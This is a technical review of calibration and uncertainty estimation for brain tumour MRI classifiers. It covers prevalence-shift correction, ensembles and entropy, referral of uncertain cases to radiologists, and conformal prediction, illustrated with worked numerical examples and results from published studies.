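Probabilities that are calibrated on a benchmark become too high in a clinic where a smaller share of scans show tumours, even if the images look the same. Suppose a faint bright spot appears in 12% of tumours and 4% of tumour-free brains. In a benchmark of 750 tumour images and 250 tumour-free ones, 90 tumours and 10 tumour-free brains would have the spot, so a calibrated network should give a 90% probability of a tumour. Among 1,000 clinic scans, of which 100 show a tumour, 12 tumours and 36 tumour-free brains would have it, so the right probability is 12 out of 48, or 25%.

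In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in 30 medical image tasks. They trained models on one mix of classes and tested them on increasingly unequal mixes, with up to ten images of the most common class for each image of the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the mix moved further from the original. Only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned recalibrating a model.

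Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it treats all classes alike, while a change in prevalence makes some classes more likely and others less. The correction that Asare used comes from Bayes' theorem:

corrected pₖ = (pₖ × qₖ / rₖ) / Σⱼ (pⱼ × qⱼ / rⱼ)

Here pₖ is the stated probability of class *k*, rₖ is the share of that class in the training data, and qₖ is its share where the classifier will be used. Training on equal numbers of images from the four classes makes every rₖ 25%, so 75% of those images show a tumour. If 10% of scans in a clinic show a tumour, split equally among the three types, qₖ is 3.33% for each tumour type and 90% for no tumour. The probabilities for the image in the softmax example then change as follows.

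| Class | Stated probability | qₖ / rₖ | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 64.4% | 0.133 | 0.0859 | 35% |
| Meningioma | 23.7% | 0.133 | 0.0316 | 13% |
| Pituitary tumour | 8.7% | 0.133 | 0.0116 | 5% |
| No tumour | 3.2% | 3.6 | 0.1152 | 47% |

The products add up to 0.2443, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The most probable class is now "no tumour", although the three tumour types together still have a probability of 53%. A program that reports only the most probable class would label this scan tumour-free. A clinic looking for any tumour should use the combined probability instead.

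For that combined probability, the correction divides the odds of a tumour by 27. A network with no information from the image should give 75%, which the correction lowers to 10%, the share of tumours in the clinic. A stated 90% becomes 25%, as with the faint bright spot, and 99% becomes 79%.

Correcting for prevalence can greatly enlarge small calibration errors. If the network states 99.9% when the right figure for the benchmark is 98%, the corrected probability is 97% instead of 64%. An error of about two points, which would look harmless in an ECE, becomes an error of 33 points. Developers therefore need good calibration near 100% before they correct for prevalence, and over-confident networks are poorly calibrated in that range.

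Godau and colleagues combine the two steps. They fit a temperature and a separate constant for each class, and weight the validation images to match the expected mix of diagnoses. This kept the calibration error close to zero across the mixes they tested, even when their estimates of prevalence were slightly wrong. In two-class tasks, recalibration reduced the rate of wrong decisions by an average of 25% in relative terms. The method needs only an estimate of how common each diagnosis is at the new site, not labelled images from there.

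Both corrections assume that each class looks the same in the clinic as in the training data. That is doubtful for the composite's "no tumour" class. Most of its images come from a single collection, while a clinic's tumour-free patients include people with strokes, inflammation and old surgical scars. Asare tested his correction by reweighting the composite's own images, so the assumption held automatically. Godau and colleagues likewise drew both mixes from the same datasets, and recommend checking the corrected model on real data from the new site.

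## Does confidence fall when the diagnosis is ambiguous?

Confidence often falls on difficult scans, but a confident answer can still be wrong. Confidence may not fall when the true diagnosis is missing from the classifier's list. In the most direct test on brain tumours, researchers used five networks together to tell glioblastoma from a single metastasis. The networks correctly classified 89% of the patients for whom their uncertainty was low and 66% of the others. Even in the low-uncertainty group, they missed more than a third of the metastases. Researchers can hardly use the public four-class datasets to test whether confidence falls in ambiguous cases, because the people who built them favoured clear examples and stored a single label for each.

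### Scans that fit more than one diagnosis

Glioblastoma and a solitary brain metastasis are the standard example of tumours that look alike. According to *Comparison of Intraoperative Ultrasound B-Mode and Strain Elastography*, each can appear on routine MRI as a single mass that takes up contrast agent, with dead or fluid-filled tissue inside it and extensive changes in the surrounding white matter. Primary central nervous system lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that starts in the brain, can resemble both, as can some conditions that aren't tumours. An abscess often forms a bright ring around a dark centre, and a large patch of inflammation from multiple sclerosis can also take up contrast agent and press on the tissue around it.

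Whether a tumour is a glioblastoma or a metastasis affects its treatment. According to *Robust performance of deep learning for distinguishing glioblastoma from single brain metastasis*, surgeons prefer to remove a metastasis in one piece, and doctors can treat one smaller than 3 to 4 cm with focused radiation. Surgeons remove as much of a glioblastoma as they safely can, and the patient then has radiotherapy with chemotherapy. If doctors suspect a metastasis, they also look for the original cancer elsewhere in the body.

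Doctors often resolve the doubt with information that a single slice doesn't contain. Several tumours, a tumour in the cerebellum or a history of cancer all make metastasis more likely. But about half of brain metastases are single, and 15% to 30% are the first sign that the patient has cancer. The ultrasound paper puts the second figure at 30% to 50%. It also reports that specialised scans of blood flow, water movement or tissue chemistry can help, although many centres don't have them. A case can therefore be ambiguous on one T1-weighted slice but fairly clear after a full examination.

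Human readers are good at distinguishing glioblastoma from brain metastasis, but their accuracy varies. In *Robust performance of deep learning for distinguishing glioblastoma from single brain metastasis*, two readers had AUCs of 0.774 and 0.904, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *Differentiation Between Glioblastoma and Metastatic Disease on Conventional MRI Imaging* (2024) reports AUCs of 0.78 for a general radiologist and 0.89 for a neuroradiologist. When these two readers also had a 3D network's output, their AUCs rose to 0.965 and 0.968, though only the general radiologist's gain was statistically significant.

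These figures measure accuracy, not how often two readers gave the same patient different diagnoses, which would measure ambiguity more directly. Asare's paper and *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification* both mention such disagreement in their introductions without giving a rate. The reader study suggests that some of the general radiologist's doubt came from the reader rather than the scan, since the same images held enough information for a network to help.

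### How well models separate the look-alikes

Models do much worse on these diagnoses than on the usual four classes. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* meta-analysis of 39 studies and 11,558 patients. The meta-analysis pools results from radiomics models, which measure properties of an outlined tumour, such as its shape and texture, and pass the measurements to a classifier. The classifier can be a deep network or an older method, so the averages cover both.

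| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, internal validation | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, external validation | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| Three-way task: glioblastoma | 84.4% | 82.5% |
| Three-way task: lymphoma | 75.0% | 94.4% |
| Three-way task: metastasis | 70.6% | Not given |

The three sensitivities in the three-way task average about 77%. On the four-class composite, Asare's six main networks still scored 90.3% to 91.7% on test images that had no detected copy in the training set and came from no patient known to be in it. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the four-class benchmark is easy partly because its classes seldom resemble each other.

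Yesil stresses that sensitivity fell by five points outside the training centres. Sensitivity for metastasis fell by more when lymphoma was added as a third option, although different studies contributed to the two tasks, and a third option makes any classification harder.

Individual deep networks can lose more performance on new patients than the pooled figures suggest. In *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis*, Tariciotti, Caccavella and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-101 network on 121 patients to distinguish glioblastoma, metastasis and lymphoma. A follow-up with the same main title tested the model on 126 new patients with tissue diagnoses. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for glioblastoma and from 0.98 to 0.73 for lymphoma. For metastasis, it was 0.63 on the new patients, and the lower end of the interval was 0.52, barely above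 chance. *MRI Deep Learning for Differentiating Glioblastoma, IDH Wild-type* quotes the first study's figures and warns that they are probably overestimates because the study was small and had no independent test set. Its own models separated glioblastoma from lymphoma with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84 on prospectively enrolled patients.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Spatial pattern-driven interpretable model and biological correlates in brain glioblastoma-lymphoma differentiation*, which mapped where glioblastomas and lymphomas occurred in 1,109 patients from five centres and added position to the usual radiomic measurements. The model reached an external AUC of 0.98. Its task was easier because it didn't have to consider metastasis, but the result still suggests that routine MRI can contain more evidence than many models use. Poor performance by one network is therefore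 weak evidence that a scan is ambiguous.

### Four reasons for doubt

A low confidence can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

| Reason | Example | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | A single ring-shaped mass that fits glioblastoma and metastasis | Other scans, the patient's history or tissue |
| Unfamiliar image | A glioma scanned after surgery, when all training scans came before surgery | Training images of that kind |
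| Wrong label | A glioma stored in the training data as a meningioma | Checking the label against the pathology report |
| Missing diagnosis | A metastasis given to the usual four-class classifier | A longer list of diagnoses, or an option to decline |

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, and more training examples of the same kind don't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, typically exposed by an unfamiliar image, and more examples can reduce it.

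Wrong training labels can lower a network's confidence even when the diagnosis is clear. Suppose a training set contains 100 gliomas that look alike, and someone has labelled 20 of them "meningioma". A network that learns these frequencies accurately will give such an image an 80% probability of glioma. A radiologist might recognise the tumour at once, but the network's output will resemble its output for an ambiguous scan.

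A diagnosis missing from the training data can have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 clinic patients have similar ring-shaped masses, of which 50 are glioblastomas, 35 metastases and 15 lymphomas. The training data for a four-class network would include only the glioblastomas. Every mass with this appearance would then be labelled "glioma", and the network could learn to give glioma a probability close to 100%. That would be statistically correct for the training data, but the diagnosis would be right for only half of the clinic patients.

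Softmax contributes to the problem because it has to divide 100% among the listed classes. It also discards the overall strength of the evidence, because adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities. With two classes, each gets 50% whether both scores are 6 or −6. Strong evidence for two competing diagnoses can therefore give the same output as a lack of evidence for either.

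### How to estimate the kind of doubt

Most methods for separating these kinds of doubt compare several predictions for one image. Monte Carlo dropout gets these predictions from a single network. During training, dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one unit. Normally all units are on when the trained network is used, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off at random, so 30 runs on one scan give 30 slightly different sets of probabilities.

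A deep ensemble instead uses separately trained networks, usually with the same design but different random starting points. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* describes the usual calculation, in which the networks' average output is the prediction and more disagreement among them means more uncertainty.

Entropy puts a number on the doubt in a set of probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ × log₂ pₖ

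With two classes, entropy is 0 if one class has a probability of 100% and 1 if each has 50%. For an ensemble, researchers can calculate the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities and the average of the networks' individual entropies. The first figure measures total doubt, and the second measures doubt within the networks. The difference, called mutual information, measures disagreement between the networks.

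Take three ensembles of four networks that choose between glioblastoma and metastasis.

| Ensemble | Probability of glioblastoma from each network | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

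The average prediction is 50:50 for both A and B, so a doctor who saw only the average could not tell them apart. In A, every network's prediction was 50:50, as expected for an ambiguous image. In B, each network was nearly certain, but their predictions conflicted. This suggests an unfamiliar image, for which the training data did not determine the answer and the predictions depended on random differences in training.

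Ensemble C could fail badly if the patient had a lymphoma. Its networks were all trained on the same two diagnoses, so they could all apply the same wrong rule to a third, and neither entropy nor disagreement would reveal the mistake. Networks that share a training set can also learn the same shortcut or the same wrong labels.

Evidential deep learning tries to get the same information from one run of one network. In the usual version, the network gives each class an amount of evidence, eₖ, which can't be negative. With K classes:

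probability of class k = (eₖ + 1) / (K + Σ eⱼ)

uncertainty = K / (K + Σ eⱼ)

With two classes and no evidence for either, the probabilities are 50:50 and the uncertainty is 1. With 98 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 50:50, but the uncertainty is only 0.01. The output can distinguish a lack of evidence from balanced evidence, which softmax can't do. Whether it does so in practice depends on training. Developers can penalise misplaced evidence only on images they have, so an abscess or an image from an unfamiliar scanner may still produce a lot of evidence.

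The extra computation doesn't always improve much on a plain softmax score. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* tested this on microscope images that might contain metastatic cancer. A single network's score had an AUC of 0.975 on one dataset. Adding uncertainty estimates from an ensemble raised the AUC to 0.980 at best, while estimates from Monte Carlo dropout lowered it to between 0.908 and 0.962. Dropout did better in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, where an ensemble of dropout networks predicted the quality of tumour outlines about as well as a deep ensemble. Neither study used brain tumour diagnoses, so the results are only a rough guide to which method to try first.

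### Five networks, glioblastoma and metastasis

Park, Eom and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation of glioblastoma from solitary brain metastasis using deep ensembles*, studied uncertainty on two diagnoses that radiologists confuse with each other. Before the journal published the work, the team presented it at two conferences, first as a poster, *Clinically Reliable Deep Learning Model for Differentiation of Glioblastoma* (Eom, You and Park, 2022), and then as an abstract, *Reliable Deep Learning Model for Differentiating Glioblastoma from Single Brain Metastasis* (Park, Eom and colleagues, 2023).

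The researchers trained an ensemble of five DenseNet121 networks on several MRI sequences from 469 patients, 300 with glioblastoma and 169 with a single metastasis. They tested it on 143 other patients, 101 with glioblastoma and 42 with metastasis, and used entropy to split these patients into low-uncertainty and high-uncertainty groups. The results below are from the 2023 abstract.

| Patients | AUC | Accuracy | Metastases recognised | Glioblastomas recognised |
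|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 0.82 | 78.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% |
| Low uncertainty | 0.78 | 89.0% | 62.5% | 94.2% |
| High uncertainty | 0.64 | 65.5% | 51.4% | 77.1% |

On patients the networks hadn't trained on, accuracy was 23.5 percentage points higher when uncertainty, measured by entropy, was low. Entropy therefore helped show which answers to trust.

However, part of that gap comes from the different mix of diagnoses in the two groups. Judging by the percentages, about 13 of the roughly 78 patients in the low-uncertainty group had a metastasis, compared with about 29 of roughly 65 in the other group. Always answering "glioblastoma" would have been right about 83% of the time in the low-uncertainty group and 55% in the other. Balanced accuracy, which removes this advantage, was 78% and 64% respectively, so the gap shrinks to 14 points.

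The low-uncertainty group also contained about 9 of the ensemble's 31 errors, and about five of these were metastases that the ensemble labelled as glioblastoma. Confidence stayed high for those patients, even though uncertainty estimates should expose this kind of confusion. The networks may have learned to favour glioblastoma because it was more common in the training data.

The poster is more favourable, with an AUC of 0.905 (95% interval 0.833 to 0.978) for 71 low-uncertainty patients, compared with 0.828 for all 143. The 2023 abstract reports 0.78 for a low-uncertainty group of similar size. The team may have retrained the networks or changed the cut-off between the two presentations. With so few metastases in the group, ranking two or three patients differently could also change the AUC considerably. Either way, the benefit of selecting low-uncertainty patients is less certain than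 any one of these figures suggests.

Eom and colleagues set a strict entropy cut-off of 0.25. If they calculated entropy with natural logarithms, an answer counted as uncertain whenever its confidence was below about 93%. With the base-2 logarithms used above, the limit would be about 96%. Their "high uncertainty" answers therefore include many that a doctor would call fairly confident.

The poster also describes a second filter, which kept only low-uncertainty cases in which the Grad-CAM heatmap overlapped well with the tumour's outline. The AUC among those patients was 0.976, but only 35 of the 143 qualified. The filter requires a tumour outline, and heatmaps are an unreliable guide to which parts of an image a network used.

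Park and colleagues tested how the ensemble handled a tumour it had no class for by giving it scans from 318 patients with meningioma. The ensemble put 292 of them (about 92%) in the high-uncertainty group, while a single DenseNet121 put only 202 (about 64%) there. This is the best evidence reviewed here that an ensemble can reduce false certainty about diagnoses outside its classes.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because averaging networks that disagree also lowers confidence for patients with familiar tumours. The ensemble was already uncertain about nearly half of the external glioblastomas and metastases. A fair comparison would set each method's cut-off so that both flagged the same share of patients with familiar tumours. Meningioma is also a fairly easy test, because it usually grows from the membranes around the brain and looks different from a glioblastoma. Lymphomas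 and abscesses would better test whether the ensemble can recognise an unlisted diagnosis that looks like a listed one.

### Uncertainty compared with experts and tissue

The conference versions compare the networks' uncertainty with whether their predictions were correct. Errors don't measure ambiguity, since a network can be wrong about a scan that every radiologist would read correctly. None of the brain tumour studies covered here compares a classifier's confidence with how much radiologists disagree about the same scans.

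The closest work is on outlining tumours. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues trained ensembles of evidential networks to outline meningiomas on 1,655 contrast-enhanced scans from 788 patients. In the study's preprint, the best ensemble gave a range for each tumour's volume, and the true volume fell within that range in 92.8% of cases. The median Dice score was 0.92 on 353 patients from elsewhere.

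UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (2026), a statement from the university where the researchers developed the method, presents these estimates as a way to support safer clinical use. That seems reasonable for outlines, but uncertainty about where a meningioma ends is different from uncertainty about whether the mass is a meningioma. All the training patients had the same diagnosis, so the networks had no way to estimate uncertainty about a tumour's type, even when their uncertainty about its edge was low. Guennoun and colleagues call their two measures "aleatoric-like" and "epistemic-like", which is sensible because such numbers may match the definitions only loosely.

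Tissue samples don't always give a clear diagnosis either. *Uncertainty-aware ensemble of foundation models differentiates glioblastoma from its mimics* (2025) notes that glioblastoma and primary lymphoma can have overlapping features under the microscope. It describes PICTURE, a system built with 2,141 pathology slides, which combines an ensemble with other methods to account for uncertainty in both its predictions and its training labels. PICTURE works on tissue rather than MRI, but ambiguous tissue matters for MRI classifiers because a study that compares one with a pathologist's first reading could count some correct answers as mistakes. Molecular tests make such errors less likely.

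### When the image may hold little of the answer

Confidence seems to fall when hardly any case in a task is predictable. The clearest example is the attempt to predict from MRI whether a glioblastoma has MGMT methylation, a chemical change that makes the tumour more sensitive to chemotherapy. In *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?*, Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues (2023) started with 585 patients, 307 with methylation and 278 without, and left out three whose images were too poor. They ran convolutional networks on the raw scans. In case their own preprocessing was at fault, they then ran convolutional networks and transformers on a standardised version of the same patients' scans.

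Average AUCs in five-fold cross-validation ranged from 0.536 to 0.631 on the standardised scans. Networks pretrained on other images had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.60, and specially designed networks had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.63.

The probabilities were equally uninformative. For one of the networks, ResNet-10, they formed a single cluster centred between 0.4 and 0.6. The log-loss levelled off at about 0.7, close to the 0.69 (−ln 0.5) that a program would get by always answering 50%. To check that the network could learn a different task, the researchers trained it to separate benign from malignant nodules on lung scans. On that task, it reached an AUC of 0.856, its log-loss fell to 0.31, and its probabilities gathered near 0 and 1.

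Heatmaps would have given the wrong impression, because they highlighted the tumour on many scans, including some that the network misclassified. The network could locate the tumour but detected little in it that distinguished the two groups.

Other researchers report much better results. *MRI-Based Radiomics for Non-Invasive Prediction of Molecular Biomarkers in Gliomas* (Panciani, 2026) reviews 70 radiomics studies, including eight on MGMT with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.93. The 70 studies averaged 140 patients, and Panciani names insufficient external validation as an obstacle to clinical use. Saeed and colleagues suggest that small datasets and weak validation inflated earlier successes. They tried and failed to reproduce some of the methods, and most of the original code was unavailable. They also note that the best entry in an international competition on the same collection scored no more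 than 0.62.

The sceptical reading fits the other evidence better. The review of 31 MGMT studies cited by Christodoulou and colleagues also found a large drop in performance on outside data. MRI may still contain some trace of methylation. Most of Saeed and colleagues' averages are slightly above 0.5, which could reflect a weak biological signal or a difference between the hospitals that contributed scans. Other kinds of scan might also show more.

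MGMT prediction is in one respect an easy test of whether a network's confidence falls when it should. Almost every case is unpredictable, so a network can do well on log-loss by assigning every patient a probability close to 50%. The clinical problem is harder because most scans may be clear and a few ambiguous, and the network has to distinguish them.

### Can the public datasets test this?

The Figshare set and the Kaggle composite contain few ambiguous cases, partly because radiologists chose the Figshare slices to show each disease well. The task also leaves out the most common ambiguities in practice. Classifiers don't have to distinguish glioblastoma from metastasis, because there is no metastasis class, or one kind of glioma from another, because both have the same label.

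In *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, most of the Swin-Tiny network's errors were confusions between glioma and meningioma, which the paper attributes to their similar appearance on single contrast-enhanced slices. But two simpler networks trained on the same images often confused gliomas with pituitary tumours, although their positions alone should usually distinguish them. The pattern of errors therefore depended on the network as well as the tumours. The paper also used logical rules to check for inconsistency, which flagged 1.2% to 2.9% of predictions. Most of the flagged cases were borderline but correct.

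The public Figshare files also omit the three radiologists' independent labels and contain only the label they agreed on. Any disagreement among the radiologists could have been used to test whether a classifier's confidence falls on ambiguous cases.

A numerical example shows what such disagreement could add. Suppose three of five radiologists call a mass a glioblastoma and two call it a metastasis. If the dataset stores only the majority answer, the training penalty is lowest when the network gives glioblastoma 100%. If it stores all five answers, the average penalty is

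−0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of glioblastoma. This is lowest at 60%, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at 99%. The network then has a reason to express doubt about this particular scan. Label smoothing doesn't do the same job, because it asks for the same small amount of doubt about every image.

All five radiologists could be wrong. A tissue diagnosis would give one definite answer per patient, and with enough similar patients, a network could learn the right probability from those answers alone, as the MGMT networks apparently did. This requires the dataset to include ambiguous patients in realistic numbers, so how those patients are selected is a bigger problem than whether the labels are votes or single diagnoses.

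Known label errors make the existing data even harder to use, because some near-duplicates in the composite have conflicting labels. If an image is stored once as a glioma and once as a meningioma, the best prediction is 50:50, even when the tumour is obvious. A study that took low confidence as a sign of ambiguity would then mistake labelling errors for ambiguous tumours.

The SARTAJ gliomas cause the opposite problem. If one of these test images is mislabelled and a network confidently gives the true diagnosis, its answer counts as a confident mistake. No one can be sure which labels are wrong. The composite's curator replaced the SARTAJ gliomas partly because models performed badly on them, but models also perform badly on unusual tumours with correct labels. Replacing images for this reason can remove ambiguous cases along with the errors and make models look more reliable than they are.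 Pathology reports could distinguish the mislabelled images from the ambiguous ones, but the public files don't include them.

BRISC2025 has a related problem. A network that learned the dataset's mixed "non-tumorous" class perfectly would assign both an abscess and a healthy brain to that class with the same confidence, even though a radiologist might suspect a tumour when looking at the abscess.

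Results may differ on less selected data. Asare contrasts the accuracies of 97% to 99% on curated collections with the 63.1% that Raviprakash and colleagues reported for a transformer on raw clinical scans with several sequences. Their task and class balance also differed, so ambiguity can't account for the whole gap, but the usual benchmarks leave out much of what makes clinical scans difficult.

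A suitable dataset would cover consecutive patients with a new brain mass. Several radiologists would independently record their diagnoses and confidence before anyone had a tissue result. Researchers could then check whether the model's uncertainty was higher when the radiologists disagreed, and whether it was also higher when they were all wrong. Even then, the patients with a tissue diagnosis would be a selected group, because doctors are less likely to take tissue when a patient has a known cancer and several typical metastases, or is too frail for surgery.

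## Does referring uncertain cases to a radiologist catch the errors?

Referring uncertain cases catches many of a classifier's errors, but not those the classifier makes with high confidence. On the Kaggle composite, referring the least certain fifth of the test images would have sent a radiologist between 52% and 85% of the errors made by each of Asare's six main networks. Referral probably works much less well on images from a new source. There is little evidence on how radiologists respond to a confidence score, and none of the studies covered here tests this with a brain tumour classifier.

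### How selective prediction works

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off, and a person handles the remaining cases. To choose the cut-off, a developer ranks test scans by confidence and counts the errors above and below each possible cut-off.

| Cut-off | Scans answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Scans referred | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
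| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 920 | 24 | 2.6% | 80 | 26 |
| 95% | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 200 | 38 |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 400 | 44 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of scans the classifier answers gives a risk-coverage curve. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would stay flat at 5%. If every wrong answer had lower confidence than every right one, the curve would reach zero after 50 referrals.

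In the example, the classifier is wrong on about one in three of the first 80 scans referred. Doubling the referrals from 200 to 400 catches only six more errors, or one for every 33 extra scans. The six errors made with above 99% confidence go unnoticed unless a radiologist reads those scans anyway.

The table's figures also hold only if the radiologist is always right, which is unlikely for scans that are hard to read. With a cut-off of 95% and a radiologist who is right on 90% of the referred scans, 20 errors remain among those scans and 12 among the others, so the total falls from 50 to 32 rather than to 12. Referring more scans stops reducing errors once the classifier is as accurate as the radiologist on the next scans in the ranking.

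### What referral would have caught on the composite

Asare reports accuracy after referring the least confident 5%, 10% and 20% of the 1,600 test images. The table converts these accuracies into the number of errors left among the images that were not referred. The last row is a weighted average of the six networks, with the weights fitted on validation images.

| Network | No referral | 5% referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | Errors caught at 20% |
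|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 71 | 50 | 43 | 34 | 52% |
| DINOv2-L | 84 | 46 | 36 | 27 | 68% |
| ViT-L/16 | 76 | 37 | 28 | 23 | 70% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 80 | 34 | 29 | 22 | 73% |
| Swin-V2-S | 88 | 51 | 34 | 18 | 80% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 74 | 31 | 21 | 11 | 85% |
| Weighted average | 72 | 36 | 17 | 3 | 96% |

EfficientNetV2-M made the fewest errors of the six networks but was the worst at flagging them. Swin-V2-S made the most errors, but after a fifth of the images had gone to a radiologist, it had about half as many errors left as EfficientNetV2-M. A hospital that plans to use referral therefore can't choose a network by its overall accuracy.

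Repeated images make these results look better than they should. EfficientNetV2-M made about four errors on test images that had a detected copy in the training set or came from a patient known to be in it. At least 30 of its 34 remaining errors must therefore be among the other 773 test images. Its error rate on the images in that group that were not referred was at least 3.9%, compared with 2.7% for all images that were not referred.

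Referral may also catch a smaller share of errors on tumours that look alike. In Park and colleagues' study of glioblastoma and single metastases, the high-uncertainty group included about 45% of the patients but only about 22 of the ensemble's 31 errors.

A confidence cut-off can let most errors through on images from a new source. MedSigLIP-448, the best single network in the table, made 375 errors on Asare's 1,675 external images, although its average confidence was probably about 98%. With an average that high, no more than about 155 answers can have had a confidence below 80%. Even if all of those were wrong, at least 220 errors would have passed an 80% cut-off. Referring a fixed share of cases, such as the fifth with the lowest confidence, would stop the number of referrals from falling too low, but it would still miss at least 40 of the 375 errors.

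### Errors that all six networks made

All six of Asare's networks misclassified the same 52 images, or 3.25% of the test folder. All six classified most of the other images correctly. A system that referred images to a radiologist only when some networks were right and others wrong would therefore miss most of the errors.

However, the networks did not always give the same wrong answer. The published error counts imply that at least 49 of the 52 shared errors were on images labelled "glioma". One network labelled 58 gliomas "meningioma", while another did so for only 29 and more often answered "no tumour". The networks must therefore have given different wrong answers on at least seven of the shared errors, and comparing their answers would have flagged those images.

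Low confidence flagged far more of the shared errors. After the weighted average referred the fifth of the images it was least confident about, only three errors of any kind remained, so nearly all the shared errors must have been among the referrals. But the images were referred by relative confidence, and Asare notes that the networks' confidences cluster near 100%, so some referred images may have had confidences that a doctor would consider high.

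Some of the 52 errors may be in the labels rather than the classifier's predictions, because the test folder includes the SARTAJ gliomas with doubtful labels. A radiologist who reviewed a mislabelled image would be correcting the dataset rather than the classifier, so the number of errors caught would overstate the benefit to patients.

### Answering with a set of diagnoses

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one, sized to contain the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases. This share is called coverage, but in selective prediction the same term means the share of scans the model answers.

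The method needs calibration scans, which have known diagnoses and played no part in training. For each one, software calculates a score that is high when the true diagnosis fits the network's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, a study of eye images, gives the standard rule. With *n* calibration scans and an accepted miss rate of α, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

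(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new scan, it keeps every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

Suppose the two highest scores among 19 calibration scans are 0.80 and 0.97. For 90% coverage, the limit is the 18th-lowest score (20 × 0.9 = 18), which is 0.80, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For 95% coverage, the limit is the 19th-lowest score, 0.97, so a probability of 3% is enough. Scan B below is the softmax example from the start.

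| Scan | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour | No tumour | Set for 90% | Set for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 2% | 1% | 1% | Glioma | Glioma |
| B | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | Glioma, meningioma | All four |
| C | 40% | 35% | 2% | 23% | Glioma, meningioma, no tumour | The same three |

A hospital could accept the network's answer when the set contains a single diagnosis, as for scan A, and refer the other scans to a radiologist, who would also see which diagnoses the network had not ruled out. Higher coverage requires larger sets, and for scan B the 95% set provides no information.

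The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new scan comes from the same source as the 19 calibration scans, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th-lowest calibration score. This holds for any network, even a poorly calibrated one, although the sets will be large if the network is bad.

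### Why the guarantee is only an average

A coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have clear scans and 100 have ambiguous ones. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 846 of the clear cases and 54 of the ambiguous ones, overall coverage is 90%, but coverage is 94% for clear scans and 54% for ambiguous ones. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) found this pattern in images of organs other than the brain. Overall coverage was 93%, but only 40% to 60% for the few images on which the model was uncertain.

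Coverage can also differ between diagnoses. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) explains that the standard method doesn't generally reach the chosen coverage within each class. In a clinic where 5% of tumours were metastases, the sets could omit the correct diagnosis for every metastasis and still include it for 95% of patients. A developer can calculate a separate limit for each class, but this takes more data. By the formula above, a class needs at least 9 calibration scans for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%, and many more for a stable limit.

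The rank argument fails if the new scans differ from the calibration scans. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) calls the required property exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test cases together would not change their statistics. Calibrating on slices from patients in the training set breaks this property, because the network gives those slices unusually good scores, which makes the limit too strict for new patients. Using the model at a new hospital also breaks it. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* treats this as a central obstacle to moving prediction models between health systems, and the eye study reports coverage on its external dataset separately instead of assuming that the guarantee applies.

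MedSigLIP-448 was 99.4% accurate on validation images, so a limit set for 90% coverage on those images would almost certainly allow no more than one diagnosis per scan. On the external images, that diagnosis would have been right at most 77.6% of the time. A hospital relying on 90% coverage would have received sets that looked confident but missed the correct diagnosis more than twice as often as expected. A set also cannot include a diagnosis that is missing from the network's list, so a four-class system with no metastasis class would have zero coverage for metastases.

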